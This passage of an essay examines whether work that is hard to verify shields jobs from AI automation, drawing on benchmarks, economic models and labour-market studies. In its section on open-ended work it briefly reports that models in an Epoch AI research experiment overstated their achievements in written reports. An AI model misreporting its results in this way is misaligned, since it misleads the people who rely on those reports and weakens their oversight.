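The directors lack this feedback as well. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that people develop reliable intuition only in fairly regular surroundings where they can learn from the results of their judgements. Someone who has overseen four mergers may be confident without being good at it. A machine that advises on mergers is therefore competing with people whose skill is unproven. That could protect those people, since nobody can show that the machine is better, or it could make it hard for them to justify their role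 when a cheaper adviser is available.

### Standards that people dispute

Suppose a city has to redraw the areas its schools serve. A program can measure how far children would travel under each plan, how evenly the plan would mix rich and poor families, and how many siblings it would separate. The program can do this for a million plans in an afternoon. But parents disagree about how much each of these matters, and some care about things the program doesn't measure.

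Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning in California, distinguished "wicked" problems from "tame" ones in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). A chess problem is tame because everybody can agree whether it is solved. A wicked problem can't be stated definitively, and its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Planners also can't make a practice attempt, because a motorway changes a city even if they later decide it was a mistake.

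A rubric can score the school plans, but whoever sets the weights takes a side. A model that finds the highest-scoring plan has solved only the tame problem that replaced the wicked one.

Some requests only look disputed because information is missing. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates the two cases mathematically. The paper defines a ceiling on how reliably any model can produce the output someone wants:

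ceiling = uncertainty that the request resolves / total uncertainty about the output

Suppose four school plans are equally likely to be the one the council wants. Identifying it takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits. If the council's written request rules out two plans, it supplies one bit, and the chance of picking the right plan is at most 1/2. The other bit might depend on where a new bridge will open. Someone can look that up and add it to the request, which raises the maximum to 1. But if it depends on values that the councillors haven't settled, no document contains the answer.

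A human planner who read the same request would face the same limit, so this limit gives planners no advantage over models. A planner can talk to the councillors, but a model can also ask questions, or prepare both remaining plans and explain the consequences of each. The council would still vote on the plan even if the model had done nearly all the preparation.

### Problems nobody assigned

In one test assignment described in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna wants to sell the flat she moved out of in August 2024. She asks whether completing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that she would meet this requirement on either date.

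The agent didn't mention that Anna has a deadline. If she sells in September 2027, the five years begin in September 2022, and she will have lived there for only about 23 months of them. If a buyer pulls out and the second sale is slow, she could lose the exclusion. Anthropic's Opus found the deadline in all five of its attempts, while OpenAI's Astra missed it in all five.

Anyone can confirm the deadline with a calendar once someone has pointed it out. Confirming that an answer has left nothing out is much harder, because the checker has to think of everything that could be missing. Surge AI therefore has tax experts decide in advance which problems a good adviser would notice. The experts then write criteria for those problems without revealing them to the agent. In another assignment, the client believes his company works only in Alabama, but a log of its crews shows jobs in five states.

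Unassigned problems therefore resist automatic checking only until an expert has found them and laboratories can train models on the resulting criteria. Opus's success also shows that current models can take this kind of initiative. But an expert can't list the problems in a new client's files without reading them, so a firm that uses the agent on real work has no such criteria to rely on.

The benchmark has 50 assignments, typically with about 30 files each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, although tax preparers are among the ten occupations that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink consider easiest to train on. But an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so a model that met each of 20 unrelated criteria 82% of the time would pass about 10% of its attempts. A client might find such work useful, but someone would have to find the remaining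 mistakes. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits if buyers think models have a lot left to learn.

Lists of the tasks in whole jobs have similar gaps. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 132 workers in six occupations to find out what they did all day. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the interviews produced 2,726 task descriptions, which the researchers merged into 202. Of these, 79 had no equivalent in the official database and 58 refined an existing entry. Another 318 people in the same occupations rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

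The researchers tested both lists on descriptions from workers whose accounts they hadn't used. Their own list covered 89% of the tasks, compared with 79% for the official one. For tasks in job advertisements, the gap was much smaller, at 72.5% to 70.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). Employers may leave the same tasks out of advertisements as the government leaves out of its list. The new list also matched only 75% of the official tasks for these occupations, perhaps because an average of 22 interviews per occupation is too few to find every task.

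A task missing from the official list may be easy to check. But Mercor built its map of benchmarks from that list, and a company that plans its training tasks the same way won't write any for the missing work. Estimates of how much AI could affect an occupation also leave out these tasks. When Wang and colleagues used the fuller list, some estimates rose and others fell. The fuller list probably has gaps too, since people can forget to mention things in an interview.

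### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Suppose a company is buying another firm and wants to know whether any of the firm's 200 customer contracts let the customer leave when the owner changes. If a model flags such a clause, a lawyer can check it by turning to the page, but the lawyer can be sure that there are none only by reading all 200 contracts, which takes as much work as doing the review without the model.

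Checking a sample helps less than one might expect. If two contracts contain the clause and the model missed both, a lawyer who reads 20 at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one. Reading 100 raises the chance to 75%.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model of this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The model compares the cost of automating a task with the wage a firm would otherwise pay. It also compares the cost of having people check the result with what the firm can afford to spend on checking. These two comparisons divide work into four regions. The region names below come from the paper, but the examples don't.

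| | The firm can afford to check | The firm can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine costs less than the wage** | *Safe Industrial Zone*: adding up invoices | *Runaway Risk Zone*: reporting that 200 contracts contain no such clause |
| **The machine costs more than the wage** | *Human Artisan Zone*: plastering a wall | *Pure Tacit Zone*: calming a frightened patient |

The Runaway Risk Zone is the important one here, because its work is hard to check but firms have a reason to automate it anyway. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to read a contract, while a model costs $1 but misses an expensive clause in an extra 1% of contracts. Having the lawyer check everything the model does costs $101, which is worse than not using the model. The other choices depend on how much a missed clause costs and who pays for it:

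| Average loss from a missed clause | Who bears the loss | Cost to the law firm of using the model unchecked, per contract |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | The law firm | $51 |
| $20,000 | The law firm | $201 |
| $20,000 | The client bears 90% | $21 |

In the first and last rows, the law firm saves money by dropping both the lawyer and the check. In the last row, the firm saves $79 per contract by doing so, but the client loses an average of $180. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of hidden harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. Expensive checking therefore doesn't reliably protect workers, and may lead to more unchecked work instead. The software company that He and colleagues studied moved partway in this direction by leaving more code changes to automated reviewers.

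Catalini and colleagues expect the region to grow, because computing gets cheaper while checking depends on people's time and experience. They describe two ways the supply of checkers could shrink. Firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become experts, which is Autor's worry about "grunt work". Existing experts also sell their knowledge as training data, as rubric writers do, and so help automate their own jobs.

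The prediction is less certain than the arithmetic, because people can also make checking easier, as Lean's users did for proofs. A model could attach the exact wording and page number of every relevant clause, so that people could at least confirm its positive findings quickly. A second model could look for clauses the first had missed. But Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other may share blind spots.

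### Decisions for which a person must answer

A radiologist who signs a report takes responsibility for the diagnosis. Even if a program reads the scan more accurately, a hospital still needs someone legally qualified to sign, and patients may want a person they can question. These reasons for keeping a radiologist apply whether or not anyone can check the program's work.

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the United States now has a persistent shortage of radiologists, although regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. The ageing population explains part of the demand, so the shortage is only weak evidence that responsibility protects a job.

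Requiring a person to sign each report also protects less work than it may seem to. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan but only four to check a program's reading, they can sign two and a half times as many reports in the same time. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless they ordered many more scans.

In *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that a job's protection comes from how tightly its tasks depend on one another. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, explains the difference between messy and clean jobs with examples from the book and from interviews with Garicano. A "clean" job is a single repeated task that someone can verify. Garicano's example is truck driving, since other people load the truck and plan the route. He thinks regulation is the main protection for clean jobs.

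A job is messy if removing one task would stop the rest from being done properly. A bank manager who looks after small businesses has a job like this. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager uses that research while talking to the client, and learns things in the conversation that change what to look up. Radiologists also have messy jobs, according to the book, because they settle treatment with colleagues and patients and train other doctors.

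How tightly a job's tasks are connected explains some things that checkability can't. Radiologists have kept their jobs even though programs read scans well and a reading is fairly easy to check against a later biopsy. But how tightly tasks are connected depends partly on how firms organise the work. Calculating tables, for example, was a messier job before de Prony divided it up.

Firms have reasons to try the same with other jobs. In earlier research, Garicano and Paul Heaton found that American police departments gained almost nothing from installing crime-mapping computers unless they also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results. Owens reports that Garicano and his co-authors found, in a working paper, that breaking jobs apart raises productivity most but can push wages down as workers crowd into the remaining tasks. So a messy job may be safe only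 until a competitor finds a way to organise the work without it.

### How well models do open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One would expect this gap if automatic checks drive progress.

An experiment by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), seems to support them. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

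However, Epoch AI could express the results as percentages because a training method has a measurable effect. The models failed at a task that could be checked, although each check was slow and expensive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that invention is hard than that a lack of checks holds models back. The models' written reports are closer to uncheckable work, and they overstated what the models had achieved in a way that a reader without the measurements might have believed.

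METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap between checkable and open-ended work can still widen while this happens. If success on checkable work rose from 40% to 90% while success on open-ended work rose from 10% to 30%, the gap would double from 30 to 60 percentage points, but models would also succeed at open-ended work three times as often. That increase matters more than the gap to people whose jobs are hard to check.

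Skills that models learn from checkable work may carry over to work that is harder to check, as when models trained to predict text learned to translate. Companies can also write more rubrics, so some work considered open-ended today may not be next year. On this evidence, a lack of easy checks slows automation but doesn't stop it, and nobody has measured the size of the slowdown.

### Whether hard-to-check jobs have kept their workers

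If checkability decided which jobs AI affected first, the effect should appear in hiring. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing website from July 2021 to July 2023. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that depended more on manual skills. Writing posts fell by about 30% and software posts by about 21%.

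The theory predicts the opposite, because a program can test code more easily than prose. One explanation is that customers can check a short article by reading it. Catalini and colleagues similarly note that the first popular uses of AI produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. But the study also ended before companies were doing much of the training on office tasks described earlier, so it can't show how that training has affected jobs.

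*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examines ordinary employment by combining records from the payroll company ADP with scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. In the paper's first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes several studies of this kind, including this one.

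Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers the whole story* points out that Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn they can't be certain AI caused the decline. American interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a firm removes some of these influences, but a firm may have had other reasons to hire fewer junior programmers in particular.

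Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though it found signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Both findings could be true, because government surveys usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job in accounting doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its product's effect on jobs, but the paper does urge caution. It notes that an earlier study judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to moving abroad, and that most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

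None of these studies isolates checkability. They mostly group jobs by exposure, and a common measure counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared that measure with their own scores for how easily a model could practise a job. Across all tasks, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of that came from physical work, which scores low on both. When they left out physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38 with exposure judged by a language model, and to −0.10 with exposure judged by people. Among desk jobs, the most exposed occupations are often not the easiest for a model to practise.

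The pattern by age doesn't fit neatly either. The average score in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's paper is 37.0 for entry-level workers and peaks at 42.9 for mid-career workers. If ease of training decided who lost work, mid-career workers should have lost more of it than entry-level workers. But firms usually find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so entry-level workers may suffer first whatever the cause.

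People who do the same work also differ in whether they use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that exposure scores explain some of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks, but far from all. In most occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers use it. Checkability can't explain that, because users and non-users do largely the same tasks.

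A better test would compare desk jobs that language models could speed up equally but whose results differ in how easy they are to check. Researchers could follow hiring in both groups from 2025, when laboratories began buying office tasks on a large scale. If hiring fell faster in the jobs that are easier to check, that would be the first good evidence that a lack of checks protects workers.
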